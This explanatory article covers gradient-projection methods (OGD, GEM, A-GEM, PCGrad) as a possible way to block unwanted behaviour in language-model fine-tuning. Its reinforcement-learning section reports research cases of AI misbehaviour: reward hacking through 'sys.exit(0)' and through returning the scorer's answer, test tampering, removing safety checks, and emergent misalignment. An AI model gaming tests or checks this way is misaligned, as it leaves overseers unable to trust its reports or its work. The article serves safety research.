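# Gradient projection from continual learning as a way to block unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning

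## What problem is gradient projection meant to solve?

A neural network learns through many small changes to its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Gradient projection edits each change before it is applied, either removing the part that lies along chosen directions or keeping only that part. The technique comes from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another, where it is meant to stop training on a new task from ruining performance on old ones. It could also be used in AI safety to stop a language model from picking up unwanted behaviour while it trains on something useful.

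### Gradient steps and forgetting

Training starts from a loss, a single number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. One can picture the whole list as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the network has weights. The arrow points the way the loss rises fastest, so a gradient step moves the weights a short distance the opposite way:

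$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g$$

$w$ is the weights, $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that scales the step. If the step is small enough, the loss falls by about $\eta$ times the squared length of $g$. This estimate treats the network as linear in its weights. A guarantee based on it is called a first-order guarantee, and it holds for very small steps but weakens as the steps grow.

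A language model goes through this process in stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a model that continues text, and fine-tuning then trains it further on narrower material. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the work after pretraining into imitation of example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In fine-tuning, developers often freeze the original weights and train an adapter, a small set of new weights added to the model. The common form, LoRA, represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin ones. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 entries, a LoRA adapter of rank 64 has about one million trainable numbers, compared with 67 million in the full matrix. Projection can be used when training either the full weights or an adapter, since it needs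 only a gradient.

A gradient depends only on the current weights and the current batch. If the batch holds no examples of an earlier task, nothing in the update acts to preserve that task, and the network can lose the earlier skill as it trains on something new. This is called catastrophic forgetting. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) showed the effect on a small network that classified images of handwritten digits. The network trained on five tasks in sequence, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. After ordinary training on all five, its accuracy on the first task was 60.6%, compared with 93.2% when it could also keep training on the data from all the earlier tasks. The network therefore had enough capacity for all five tasks, and lost the first skill only because of the order in which the data arrived.

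That comparison also separates continual learning from multitask learning, which uses similar methods. In continual learning, the tasks come one after another and the old data is no longer available. In multitask learning, all the data is available at once, but the tasks' gradients may conflict, meaning that two gradients have a negative inner product (multiply matching entries, then add). For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (−2, 1) have an inner product of −2, so a small step down the first loss raises the second.

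Language models also forget. For *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek trained a model of 1.3 billion weights on code and then on mathematics. Its score on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, rose from 12.2% to 25.0% after the code stage, then fell back to 12.2% after the mathematics stage. When DeepSeek instead mixed code and mathematics in a single stage, the model scored 29.3%.

Losses are not always that large. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) examined almost 30 pairings of a model with a training method and counted the questions that each model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, well below what the continual-learning literature had led them to expect. They add that some newly wrong answers may occur because knowledge has become harder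 to draw out rather than because it is gone.

When forgetting does occur, the usual remedy is replay, which mixes old data into the new training. But the original data is often inaccessible, according to *A Deafening Silence* (2026), a study of forgetting in models of up to 12 billion weights. Projection is attractive in this case because it can store directions instead of data.

### What reinforcement learning can teach by accident

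Imitation training gives the model a text to copy. Reinforcement learning gives it only a score for the text it has produced, and the policy gradient turns that score into an update. In Lambert's account the update has two factors, here written for a prompt $x$ and a sampled answer $y$:

$$\Delta w \propto A \,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(y \mid x)$$

The first factor, $A$, is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer scored than average. The second is the direction in weight space that makes the answer more likely. Training makes better-than-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

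Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a popular way to compute the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* introduced it. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, a grader scores each one, and the advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question. If one answer earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful answer has an advantage of about 7.9 and each failure has an advantage of about −0.13. Training therefore reinforces a rare success very strongly, whether it was honest or a trick.

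Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty, a loss term that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage. The penalty discourages drift in general, not any particular behaviour. Lambert notes that many training set-ups for reasoning models now switch it off.

The true reward is a score that would measure the behaviour developers want. Training instead optimises a proxy reward, such as a learned estimate of human approval or the result of a set of software tests. Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in how reward is measured instead of doing the task. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it as a shift towards outputs that raise the proxy while the true reward falls. They warn that automatic checks have the same problem,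 because a check of only the final result does not cover how the model produced it.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, with a prompt that hinted at the available loopholes. One loophole was the Python line `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the program and reports success before any test has run. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, the share of hacked answers reached about 100% by the end of training. The behaviour also occurs in environments that were not rigged. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write fast numerical code. It submitted code that looked up and returned the answer the scoring program had already calculated.

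Reward hacking produces bad code, but the larger worry is emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole and did not mention it. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including the claim that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Fine-tuning on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had explicitly asked for. The second control suggests that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

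The evidence on whether reward hacking has the same effect is mixed. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, scores for misaligned behaviour rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs that never learned to. Their tests included a scenario in which the model could fabricate evidence against a colleague to expand its own role. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied an OpenAI reasoning model that had learned to tamper with tests about 80% of the time under a weak grader. It scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, but it was more deceptive about tools it did not have, and more likely to remove safety checks, than a copy trained under a strict grader. The two experiments used different models and measures, so their results do not directly contradict each other. In both, training on a narrow cheat changed the model's behaviour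 in other situations, but it is less clear how far the change spreads.

### Projection and its price

Projection offers a way to allow some changes to the weights and refuse others. It begins with a protected subspace, the set of directions along which updates may not move the weights. Let $v_1, \dots, v_k$ be mutually perpendicular arrows that span this subspace. The projected gradient is

$$\tilde g = g - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\langle g, v_i\rangle}{\langle v_i, v_i\rangle}\, v_i$$

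where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Each term in the sum is the part of $g$ that lies along one protected direction, and the formula subtracts them all. Farajtabar and colleagues use it in orthogonal gradient descent, which takes its protected directions from the network's outputs on old tasks.

Suppose a network has two weights, the gradient of the new task is (3, 4), and the protected direction is (1, 0). The inner product of the two vectors is 3, so the formula subtracts 3 × (1, 0) from the gradient and leaves (0, 4). Suppose also that the old skill depends on an output equal to the first weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step changes the weights by (−0.3, −0.4) and lowers that output by 0.3. The projected step changes them by (0, −0.4) and leaves the output unchanged.

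Projection can slow learning on the new task. In the example, the ordinary step lowers the new loss by 25 times the learning rate to first order, since 3² + 4² = 25. The projected step lowers it by 16 times the learning rate, which is 36% less. Farajtabar and colleagues prove that, in general, a projected step lowers the new loss to first order by the learning rate times the squared length of the projected gradient. That quantity is never negative, so a small enough projected step does not make the new task worse.

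The same figure is the squared cosine of the angle between the two arrows, (3, 4) and (1, 0), which is (3/5)² = 0.36. In general, the share of first-order progress that projection gives up is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradient and the protected subspace. This share is zero when the gradient is perpendicular to the subspace and rises to one when the gradient lies wholly inside it, in which case the new task cannot train at all. A longer step recovers some of the loss. Stretching (0, 4) back to the original length of 5 gives a gain of 20 units, which reduces the shortfall to 20%, but the first-order guarantee becomes less reliable as steps get longer.

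Projecting out a fixed number of protected directions tends to remove a smaller share of the gradient in a larger network. If a gradient pointed in a random direction in a space of a billion dimensions, projecting out 200 directions would remove on average one five-millionth of its squared length. But real gradients are not random, and if a useful task and a protected behaviour rely on the same weights in similar ways, the squared cosine between their gradients can be high even in a very large network.

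The guarantee weakens if the example changes slightly. Let the old output be the first weight plus the square of the second, and let the second weight start at zero. The gradient of this output is still (1, 0), so the projection is the same as before. The projected step now moves the second weight to −0.4, which changes the old output by 0.16. A learning rate ten times smaller cuts that error a hundredfold, to 0.0016.

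Within a single layer, an update can preserve the outputs on stored inputs exactly. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. If the stored input is (1, 0), a layer with weights (a, b) returns a, so changing b by any amount does not affect the output. More generally, if the stored inputs are stacked as the rows of a matrix, an update confined to that matrix's null space (the set of directions it sends to zero) leaves the layer's outputs on those inputs unchanged.

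The inputs to a layer deep in the network are activations, the numbers the network computes on its way from prompt to answer. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, layers pass information through the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Removing a direction in activation space changes what the model computes on a given input, whereas removing a direction in weight space restricts the changes training can make.

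### From keeping skills to blocking habits

Gradient projection is meant to keep new training from erasing a model's existing skills. The safety proposal is that it might also keep fine-tuning from introducing unwanted behaviour.

One approach treats good behaviour as the old skill to preserve. A developer collects alignment data, a small set of examples of wanted behaviour such as honest answers or refusals to help with a crime, and uses its gradients to constrain training on another task. A more direct approach is to look for the gradient direction associated with the unwanted behaviour and remove it from every update. For a model that trains on programming problems, that would mean keeping the part of the gradient that improves its programs and removing the part that makes `sys.exit(0)` more likely.

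The projection formula can remove any direction from the gradient, but a developer has to find that direction first. An old skill already exists in the network, where a developer can measure it, but training has not yet created the unwanted habit. The useful and harmful parts of the gradient may also largely overlap, in which case the squared cosine is large and blocking the habit also blocks much of the learning. Whether projection can work despite these difficulties is an open question.

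## What does orthogonal gradient descent guarantee?

Orthogonal gradient descent, or OGD, applies the projection formula to all of a network's weights at once. Under idealised conditions, it provably leaves the network's outputs on old examples unchanged. Real networks do not meet those conditions, and in most experiments OGD reduces forgetting but does not stop it.

### How the algorithm works

Farajtabar and colleagues start with a network already trained on an old task. For each example from that task, they compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. In a classifier, the outputs are logits, one score per class, which the network converts into probabilities. A logit changes fastest when the weights move along its gradient and, to first order, doesn't change when they move at right angles to that gradient.

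A task with 1,000 examples and ten classes has 10,000 of these gradients. Farajtabar and colleagues store only the gradient of the correct class's logit, for 200 examples from each task. Storing more brought diminishing returns.

The projection formula requires perpendicular vectors, but the stored gradients usually aren't perpendicular. The Gram–Schmidt procedure makes them so by taking them in turn and subtracting from each one its components along those already processed. Suppose the stored gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Gram–Schmidt keeps (1, 0, 0) and turns (1, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 0). A new gradient of (2, 3, 4) then projects to (0, 0, 4), which is perpendicular to both original gradients. Without this step, the formula would give (−2.5, 0.5, 4), whose inner product with (1, 0, 0) is −2.5, so the update would still disturb an old output.

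Training on the new task then runs as usual, except that the algorithm projects every gradient before applying it. When the task ends, the algorithm computes output gradients for that task too, orthogonalises them against the stored gradients, and adds them to the store. It cannot recompute the older gradients because the older data is gone, so they become less accurate as the weights change.

Many related methods store gradients of the loss instead. The two are linked by the chain rule:

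$$\nabla L(x) = \nabla f(x)\;\ell'\big(f(x), y\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output on example $x$, $y$ is the correct answer, and $\ell'$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output. For the standard classification loss, $\ell'$ is the predicted probability minus the target. If the network gives the right class a probability of 99.9%, $\ell'$ is −0.001 for the correct logit, and the loss gradient is nearly zero. Farajtabar and colleagues prefer the output gradient because it does not shrink in this way.

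Projection depends on a gradient's direction and not its length, so a small loss gradient does no harm by itself unless it is exactly zero. But when a method averages loss gradients over many examples, the badly fitted examples dominate the average. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* that the tasks a network has learned best therefore contribute least to the protection. The same problem would arise with alignment data. A model that already refuses dangerous requests reliably has tiny loss gradients on most examples of refusal, so an average would mainly reflect the few it handles badly.

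### Progress on the new task

A small enough projected step does not make the new task worse, and Farajtabar and colleagues' proof of this descent lemma takes three lines. Let $p$ be the part of the gradient $g$ that lies in the protected subspace, so that $g = \tilde g + p$, where $\tilde g$ is the projected gradient. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\langle -\tilde g,\, g\rangle &= \langle -\tilde g,\, \tilde g + p\rangle \\
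&= -\|\tilde g\|^2 - \langle \tilde g,\, p\rangle \\
&= -\|\tilde g\|^2 \;\le\; 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line follows because $\tilde g$ and $p$ are perpendicular, and the inner product of a step with the gradient gives the first-order change in the loss.

This result is weak. It guarantees no minimum rate of progress, and it does not show that training reaches the best weights for the new task, since training can stall while the loss is still high. The lemma also implies nothing about old tasks, because it would hold even if the protected directions were random.

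The 2019 evidence on old tasks came from small experiments with images of handwritten digits and a network of about 90,000 weights. Farajtabar and colleagues ran three tests. The permuted test used five sets of shuffled pixels, the rotated test turned the digits a further 10 degrees with each task, and the split test gave each task two of the ten digits and its own output layer. The table gives accuracy on the first task after training on all five. A-GEM is a related method that stores old examples instead of gradients.

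| Method | Permuted | Rotated | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 60.6% | 62.9% | 88.2% |
| OGD | 79.5% | 75.6% | 98.6% |
| A-GEM | 85.5% | 72.6% | 92.9% |
| Joint training on all data so far | 93.2% | 92.1% | 99.6% |

On the permuted digits, OGD closed a little over half of the gap between plain and joint training. It did not visibly impair new learning, since accuracy on the fifth task was 92.4% with and without OGD. But Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates weakened the protection, and that every method they tried did badly when tasks differed greatly, for example when the digits were rotated by more than 90 degrees.

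### When old outputs stay exactly fixed

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved a much stronger result for an idealised network. They work in the neural tangent kernel regime, which describes extremely wide networks. As a network's layers widen, its weights need to move less to fit the data, and in the limit of infinite width the output gradients stay constant throughout training. The network is then linear in its weights:

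$$f(x; w) = f(x; w_0) + \langle \nabla f(x; w_0),\; w - w_0\rangle$$

where $w_0$ is the starting weights. The neural tangent kernel itself is the inner product of two examples' output gradients. It measures how far a training step on one example moves the output on the other.

Take an example $x$ from an old task $k$, and suppose its output gradient is in the store. The theorem is that after training on any later task $\tau$,

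$$f_\tau(x) = f_k(x)$$

In a linear network, the change in the output since task $k$ is the inner product of $\nabla f(x)$ with the total movement of the weights. Every projected step since then was perpendicular to $\nabla f(x)$, so their sum is too, and the change is zero. This is stronger than a first-order guarantee because it holds for any number of tasks and for steps of any size.

The guarantee, however, requires that output gradients never change. In a real network they change as the weights change, so the stored gradients no longer match the current ones. To measure the effect, Bennani and colleagues built OGD+, a variant that keeps some old examples and recomputes their gradients at the end of each task. They compared average forgetting, the drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy, in percentage points.

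| Benchmark | Weights per training example | OGD | OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted digits, 15 tasks | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated digits, 15 tasks | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100), 20 tasks | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| Photographs of birds (CUB-200), 10 tasks | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Fresh gradients cut forgetting by a third to a half on both digit benchmarks, where the network had few weights for the amount of data. They made no difference on the photographs, which Bennani and colleagues take as a sign that gradients drift less when a network has many weights for the amount of data. In a separate test, widening the network also reduced forgetting on the stored examples, as the theory predicts.

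But OGD still lost 13 to 21 points on the photographs. If the gradients barely changed there, staleness cannot be the main reason. A more likely reason is that the store did not hold the gradient of every old training example, as the theorem assumes. OGD does not directly protect an example whose gradient is missing from the store. Suppose the store holds only (1, 0) and a similar old example has the gradient (0.9, 0.4). A step along (0, 1) changes the similar example's output but not the stored example's. Bennani and colleagues also bound the error on unseen examples. Their bound for ordinary training has an extra term for forgetting that the bound for OGD does not, but the derivation again assumes a complete store.

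The theorem also preserves only the outputs whose gradients are stored. If only the correct class's logit is protected, a classifier can still change its answer when another class's logit rises. This would be a serious gap for a language model, which has a logit for every token in its vocabulary at every position in the text. And since the theorem preserves old outputs whether they were right or wrong, a model that refused nine out of ten dangerous requests before training would at best still fail on the tenth.

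### What the update has to be perpendicular to

Some training methods rescale the gradient before applying it, which can undo the protection. *ONG* (Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati, 2025) combines OGD with the natural gradient, which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. That matrix measures how strongly the network's output probabilities change when the weights move in a given direction, so the natural gradient takes longer steps in directions where they change little. ONG rescales both the new gradient and the stored gradients this way, then projects as usual.

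The combination performed much worse than OGD. After 15 permuted-digit tasks, its average accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 82.7% for OGD, and its average forgetting was 58.7 points, compared with 4.2. It learned the final task slightly better than OGD (96.4% against 93.4%), so its low average accuracy came from forgetting earlier tasks. Yadav and colleagues conclude that Fisher rescaling and ordinary projection are in "fundamental tension" and suspect that the projection must match the geometry of the natural gradient.

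A likely reason, judging from the algebra, is that ONG makes the step perpendicular to the rescaled gradient, whereas an old output stays fixed to first order only if the step is perpendicular to its original gradient. Suppose an old output has the gradient (1, 1) and rescaling halves the second entry, so ONG stores (1, 0.5). The step (1, −2) is perpendicular to the stored vector, but its inner product with (1, 1) is −1, so the old output changes. The descent lemma in *ONG* has a similar flaw. It shows that the step has a favourable inner product with the natural gradient, which does not ensure that the loss falls.

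The same problem arises with language models, because Adam, the optimiser developers most often use to train them, also rescales each entry of the gradient. If Adam rescales the gradient after it has been projected, the final step is generally no longer perpendicular to the stored directions. Projecting the final step restores the first-order guarantee. Farajtabar and colleagues used plain gradient steps and left Adam to future work.

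### When projection finds the best weights

The descent lemma leaves open whether OGD ever reaches the best weights for a new task. Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, show that it does in linear regression, provided that the tasks are compatible. Each task supplies a matrix of inputs $X_t$ and a list of targets $y_t$, and the loss is $\|X_t w - y_t\|^2$. The output on an input is its inner product with the weights, so the output gradient is the input itself and never goes stale. The OGD update becomes

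$$w \leftarrow w - \gamma\, K K^\top h$$

where $h$ is the gradient of the new loss and $\gamma$ is the step size. The columns of $K$ are perpendicular arrows of length one that span the null space shared by all the earlier input matrices. Multiplying by $KK^\top$ therefore keeps only the part of the gradient that leaves every earlier output unchanged.

Peng and colleagues assume that at least one set of weights is optimal for every task. Under this assumption, OGD converges to weights that minimise the new loss among all those that are optimal for the earlier tasks. These include the shared optimum, so the resulting weights are optimal for every task. Projection therefore doesn't worsen the final result, although it may make training take longer.

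If the old and new tasks have no shared optimum, the method can become what Peng and colleagues call "obsessed with the past". Suppose the old task requires the first weight to be 0 and the new task requires it to be 1. The protected direction is (1, 0), and the new task's gradient lies entirely along it, so the projection removes the whole gradient. The network stays at the old solution and never learns the new task.

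That could be the right outcome for a developer who wants to preserve a safety behaviour no matter what else is lost. But projection blocks a harmless new task just as strongly if the task requires changing the same outputs. No known method can efficiently detect this conflict beforehand in every case, because checking whether a set of tasks shares an optimum is NP-hard.

### Overlap between tasks

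Compatibility is partly a matter of degree. Doan and colleagues, also working with linearised networks, define forgetting as the sum of the squared changes in the old outputs. For plain training on one later task, their bound is

$$\text{forgetting} \;\le\; \sigma^2 \,\cos^2(\theta)\, \|r\|^2$$

The factor $\sigma$ measures how strongly the old outputs respond to a change in the weights. The angle $\theta$ is the smallest angle between the subspace spanned by the old task's output gradients and the subspace spanned by the new task's. The factor $r$ is a rescaled version of the network's remaining error on the new task. The network forgets nothing if it already solves the new task, because $r$ is then zero, or if the two subspaces are perpendicular, because $\cos\theta$ is then zero. The risk of forgetting is greatest when the tasks use the same directions but require different outputs.

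Doan and colleagues then analyse a projection method closely related to OGD. Projection removes the stored directions from both tasks, so only the remaining overlap can cause forgetting. No overlap remains if the stored directions span the old task's whole subspace, but if they are only a sample, the network can still forget whatever the sample missed.

The choice of directions therefore matters. Doan and colleagues propose PCA-OGD, which replaces randomly chosen gradients with their principal components, the directions along which those gradients vary most. They find that this helps most when the tasks' data share some structure.

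Projection also removes more of the useful gradient as this overlap grows, so it removes much of it in the cases where it prevents real damage. When tasks barely overlap, projection removes little, but plain training would have done little damage anyway.

### Memory and room to learn

Each stored gradient contains one number for every trainable weight. For a language model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per number, one gradient takes 16 gigabytes and 200 take 3.2 terabytes. Each training step also has to compute an inner product with every stored gradient. Training an adapter instead greatly reduces both storage and computation. With 100 million trainable weights, 200 gradients take 40 gigabytes. Bennani and colleagues used small networks on their photograph benchmarks because OGD ran into memory limits on larger ones.

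The store of past gradients also grows with every task. *SketchOGD* (2023) addresses this with matrix sketching, which replaces the stored gradients with a smaller, approximate summary. In tests, it tended to outperform other memory-saving versions of OGD. A small summary loses little protection if a few directions account for most of the variation in the gradients, but it can lose more otherwise.

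Each independent direction in the store also leaves one fewer for new learning, so a network with $d$ weights and $k$ protected directions has $d - k$ left and cannot learn at all when $k$ reaches $d$. In Peng and colleagues' account, the set of weights optimal for all tasks so far can only shrink or stay the same as tasks accumulate. The digit networks of 2019 were far from this limit, since 800 stored gradients from four tasks take up less than 1% of the available directions. For a language model with billions of weights, memory for storing gradients would run out long before the directions did.

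The number of blocked directions can be misleading, though, because even a few may include the ones a new task needs. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026) ran OGD on the split-digits test with a network of about 620,000 weights. Accuracy on the first task stayed at 99.9%, but accuracy on the last task, just after training on it, was 42.7%, compared with 91.0% for plain training. The memory figures imply that OGD stored about 600 gradients, or 0.1% of all directions. The cause of the low accuracy is uncertain, since Farajtabar and colleagues' network, which had a separate output layer for each task, reached 99.2% on the last task of a similar test.

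Singh and colleagues propose SFAO, which projects only some gradients. It compares each new gradient with a random sample of stored gradients and finds the highest cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two gradients). It applies the new gradient unchanged if this similarity is above an upper threshold, discards it if the similarity is below a lower threshold, and projects it otherwise. SFAO also avoids storing near-duplicate gradients. On five permuted-digit tasks, it reduced storage from 7,278 megabytes to 155, while average accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.9% at the best threshold they tried. On small photographs in ten categories, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 65.3%.

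The saving is real, but the acceptance rule weakens the guarantee. Singh and colleagues argue that an accepted gradient is safe because even its lowest similarity to the sampled gradients is positive. But the rule checks only the highest similarity, so it can accept a gradient that closely matches one stored gradient and conflicts with another. For example, if the store holds (1, 0) and (−1, 0.2), a new gradient of (1, 0) passes with a perfect score, even though applying it directly raises the loss whose gradient is (−1, 0.2).

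Their experiments also include a harder test of OGD itself, with ten tasks drawn from CIFAR-100 and a much larger image network. OGD reached 71.4% on the last task, compared with 46.8% for plain training. Average accuracy on the nine earlier tasks, which OGD was supposed to protect, was 9.8% with or without it. OGD could store at most 1,000 directions on this benchmark, for a network with tens of millions of weights, so a larger store might have done better. Bennani and colleagues also tested OGD on CIFAR-100, but with a much smaller network, and found that it raised average accuracy from 50.8% to 61.8%.

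## How do GEM and PCGrad handle conflicting gradients?

Orthogonal gradient descent blocks all movement along a protected direction, including movement that would improve the old task. GEM, A-GEM and PCGrad instead change the gradient only when two tasks conflict. GEM and A-GEM come from continual learning, and PCGrad comes from multitask learning. SafeGrad and NeuronGuard apply the same idea to language models, with alignment data as one of the tasks.

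### The smallest change that avoids a conflict

Gradient Episodic Memory, or GEM, keeps a small store of examples from each old task. At every training step, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, compute the gradient $g$ of the new loss and, for each old task $k$, the gradient $g_k$ of the loss on its stored examples. To first order, a step against some vector $\tilde g$ changes the old loss by $-\eta\langle \tilde g, g_k\rangle$, so the old loss does not rise as long as this inner product is not negative. GEM looks for the vector closest to $g$ that meets this condition for every old task:

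$$\min_{\tilde g}\ \tfrac12\|\tilde g - g\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle \tilde g, g_k\rangle \ge 0 \ \text{ for every old task } k$$

If $g$ already meets every condition, GEM leaves it alone. Otherwise the solution has the form

$$\tilde g = g + \sum_k v_k\, g_k, \qquad v_k \ge 0$$

GEM therefore adds just enough of the old tasks' gradients to cancel the conflicts. In this form, it only has to solve for one number $v_k$ per old task. With 20 tasks, that is at most 19 numbers, even though Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's image network had 1.1 million weights.

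GEM differs from full orthogonality when the tasks agree. Suppose an old loss has the gradient (1, 0) and the new gradient is (3, 4). Full orthogonality removes the shared direction, leaving (0, 4). GEM keeps (3, 4) because that step also lowers the old loss. If the new gradient is (−3, 4), both methods give (0, 4).

Old tasks can therefore get better under GEM. On 20 tasks of rotated digits, with one pass through 1,000 examples per task, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured a final average accuracy of 86% for GEM and 53% for plain training. Under GEM, accuracy on the earlier tasks ended an average of 5 points higher than just after the network learned them. With five passes per task, it ended 2 points lower under GEM and 40 points lower under plain training.

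A one-sided rule makes sense only for a loss, where lower is better. It doesn't suit orthogonal gradient descent, which protects outputs, because a change in an output is not good or bad in itself. The rule is attractive for alignment data because a model that refuses nine out of ten dangerous requests could still learn to refuse the tenth.

GEM also avoids stale gradients, because it recomputes each $g_k$ at the current weights. It must therefore store old examples and process them at every step. A developer with a fixed set of alignment data can easily store these examples, but the computation grows with each added task.

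### One constraint in place of many

Averaged GEM (A-GEM) replaces all the constraints with one. In *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) draw a random batch from the stored examples of all old tasks, compute a single reference gradient, $g_{\text{ref}}$, and require that the update not conflict with it.

The formula follows in a few lines. If $\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle \ge 0$, the gradient stays as it is. If not, the nearest allowed vector lies on the boundary, where the inner product is exactly zero. To find it, introduce a multiplier $\alpha \ge 0$ for the constraint and minimise

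$$\tfrac12\|\tilde g - g\|^2 - \alpha\,\langle \tilde g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\tilde g$ to zero gives $\tilde g = g + \alpha\, g_{\text{ref}}$. Substituting this into $\langle \tilde g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle = 0$ gives $\alpha = -\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle / \|g_{\text{ref}}\|^2$, which is positive because the gradients conflict. Hence

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{ref}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{ref}}$$

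This is the ordinary projection formula with one protected direction, switched on only during a conflict.

In Chaudhry and colleagues' tests, A-GEM reached about the same average accuracy as GEM while running about 100 times faster and using a tenth of the memory. It also corrected the gradient less often, whereas GEM had to do so at almost every step as tasks accumulated. Simple probability suggests why. A random gradient has an even chance of conflicting with the gradient of any one old task, so it avoids conflict with 19 mutually perpendicular task gradients only about once in 524,000 tries.

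The saving weakens protection, because averaging can hide a conflict with one task. Suppose two old tasks have the gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 1), which average to (1, 0.5). A new gradient of (1, 0) has a positive dot product with the average, so A-GEM applies it unchanged, and the second task's loss rises. Chaudhry and colleagues found that GEM did better on the worst-affected task, while A-GEM did better on average. Applied to alignment data, an averaged constraint would allow a model to become less honest as long as it improved enough at refusing dangerous requests. Separate constraints for honesty and refusal would prevent this, to first order.

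### PCGrad projects both gradients

In multitask learning, the tasks are learned together, so there is no reason to protect one over another. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced PCGrad, which compares the tasks' gradients in pairs. If two conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that lies along the other, then adds up the results. With more than two tasks, it compares each gradient with the others in random order.

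The gradients (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) conflict because their inner product is −0.5. PCGrad removes the first gradient's component along the second, which gives (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4). It then removes the second gradient's component along the original first gradient, which gives (−0.5, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). The PCGrad update is the sum of these results, (0.8, 1.4), whereas the sum of the original gradients is (0.5, 1).

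To first order, the plain step lowers the two losses by 0.5 and 0.75 times the learning rate, and the PCGrad step lowers them by 0.8 and 1.0 times. So the plain step already helps both tasks despite the conflict. PCGrad's advantage here comes almost entirely from taking a longer step. The two updates point within about three degrees of each other, and a plain step lengthened by 44% to match PCGrad's would lower the losses by 0.72 and 1.08 times the learning rate.

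With two tasks, PCGrad is in fact a weighted sum whose weights change at every step. Writing $\kappa = -\langle g_1, g_2\rangle$ for the size of the conflict,

$$g_{\text{PC}} = \Big(1 + \frac{\kappa}{\|g_1\|^2}\Big) g_1 + \Big(1 + \frac{\kappa}{\|g_2\|^2}\Big) g_2$$

In the example the weights are 1.5 and 1.4. They differ much more when one gradient is much longer than the other. If the gradients have lengths 1 and 10 and a cosine of −0.5, the short one gets a weight of 6 and the long one 1.05. To first order, the weighted sum then lowers both losses, whereas a plain sum would raise the loss on the task with the short gradient.

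Yu and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for two tasks with convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no false minima). Let $\beta$ limit how fast the gradient of the combined loss $L$ can change as the weights move. If the step size $t$ is at most $1/\beta$, each step taken during a conflict satisfies

$$L(w_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; L(w) - \frac{t}{2}\,(1 - \cos^2\phi)\,\|g_1 + g_2\|^2$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The loss keeps falling until training reaches the minimum or the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In the second case $\cos^2\phi = 1$, the projections remove everything, and training stops.

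That stopping point can be far from the minimum. For example, a network with one weight might have two losses, $w^2$ and $4(w-1)^2$. Their sum is smallest at $w = 0.8$, but the gradients are exactly opposed everywhere between 0 and 1, so PCGrad started at 0.2 would never move. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) calls such a point Pareto-stationary, meaning that no small step lowers both losses. Yu and colleagues say that gradients from random batches are almost never exactly opposed, and that they did not see the slowdown that nearly opposed gradients could cause.

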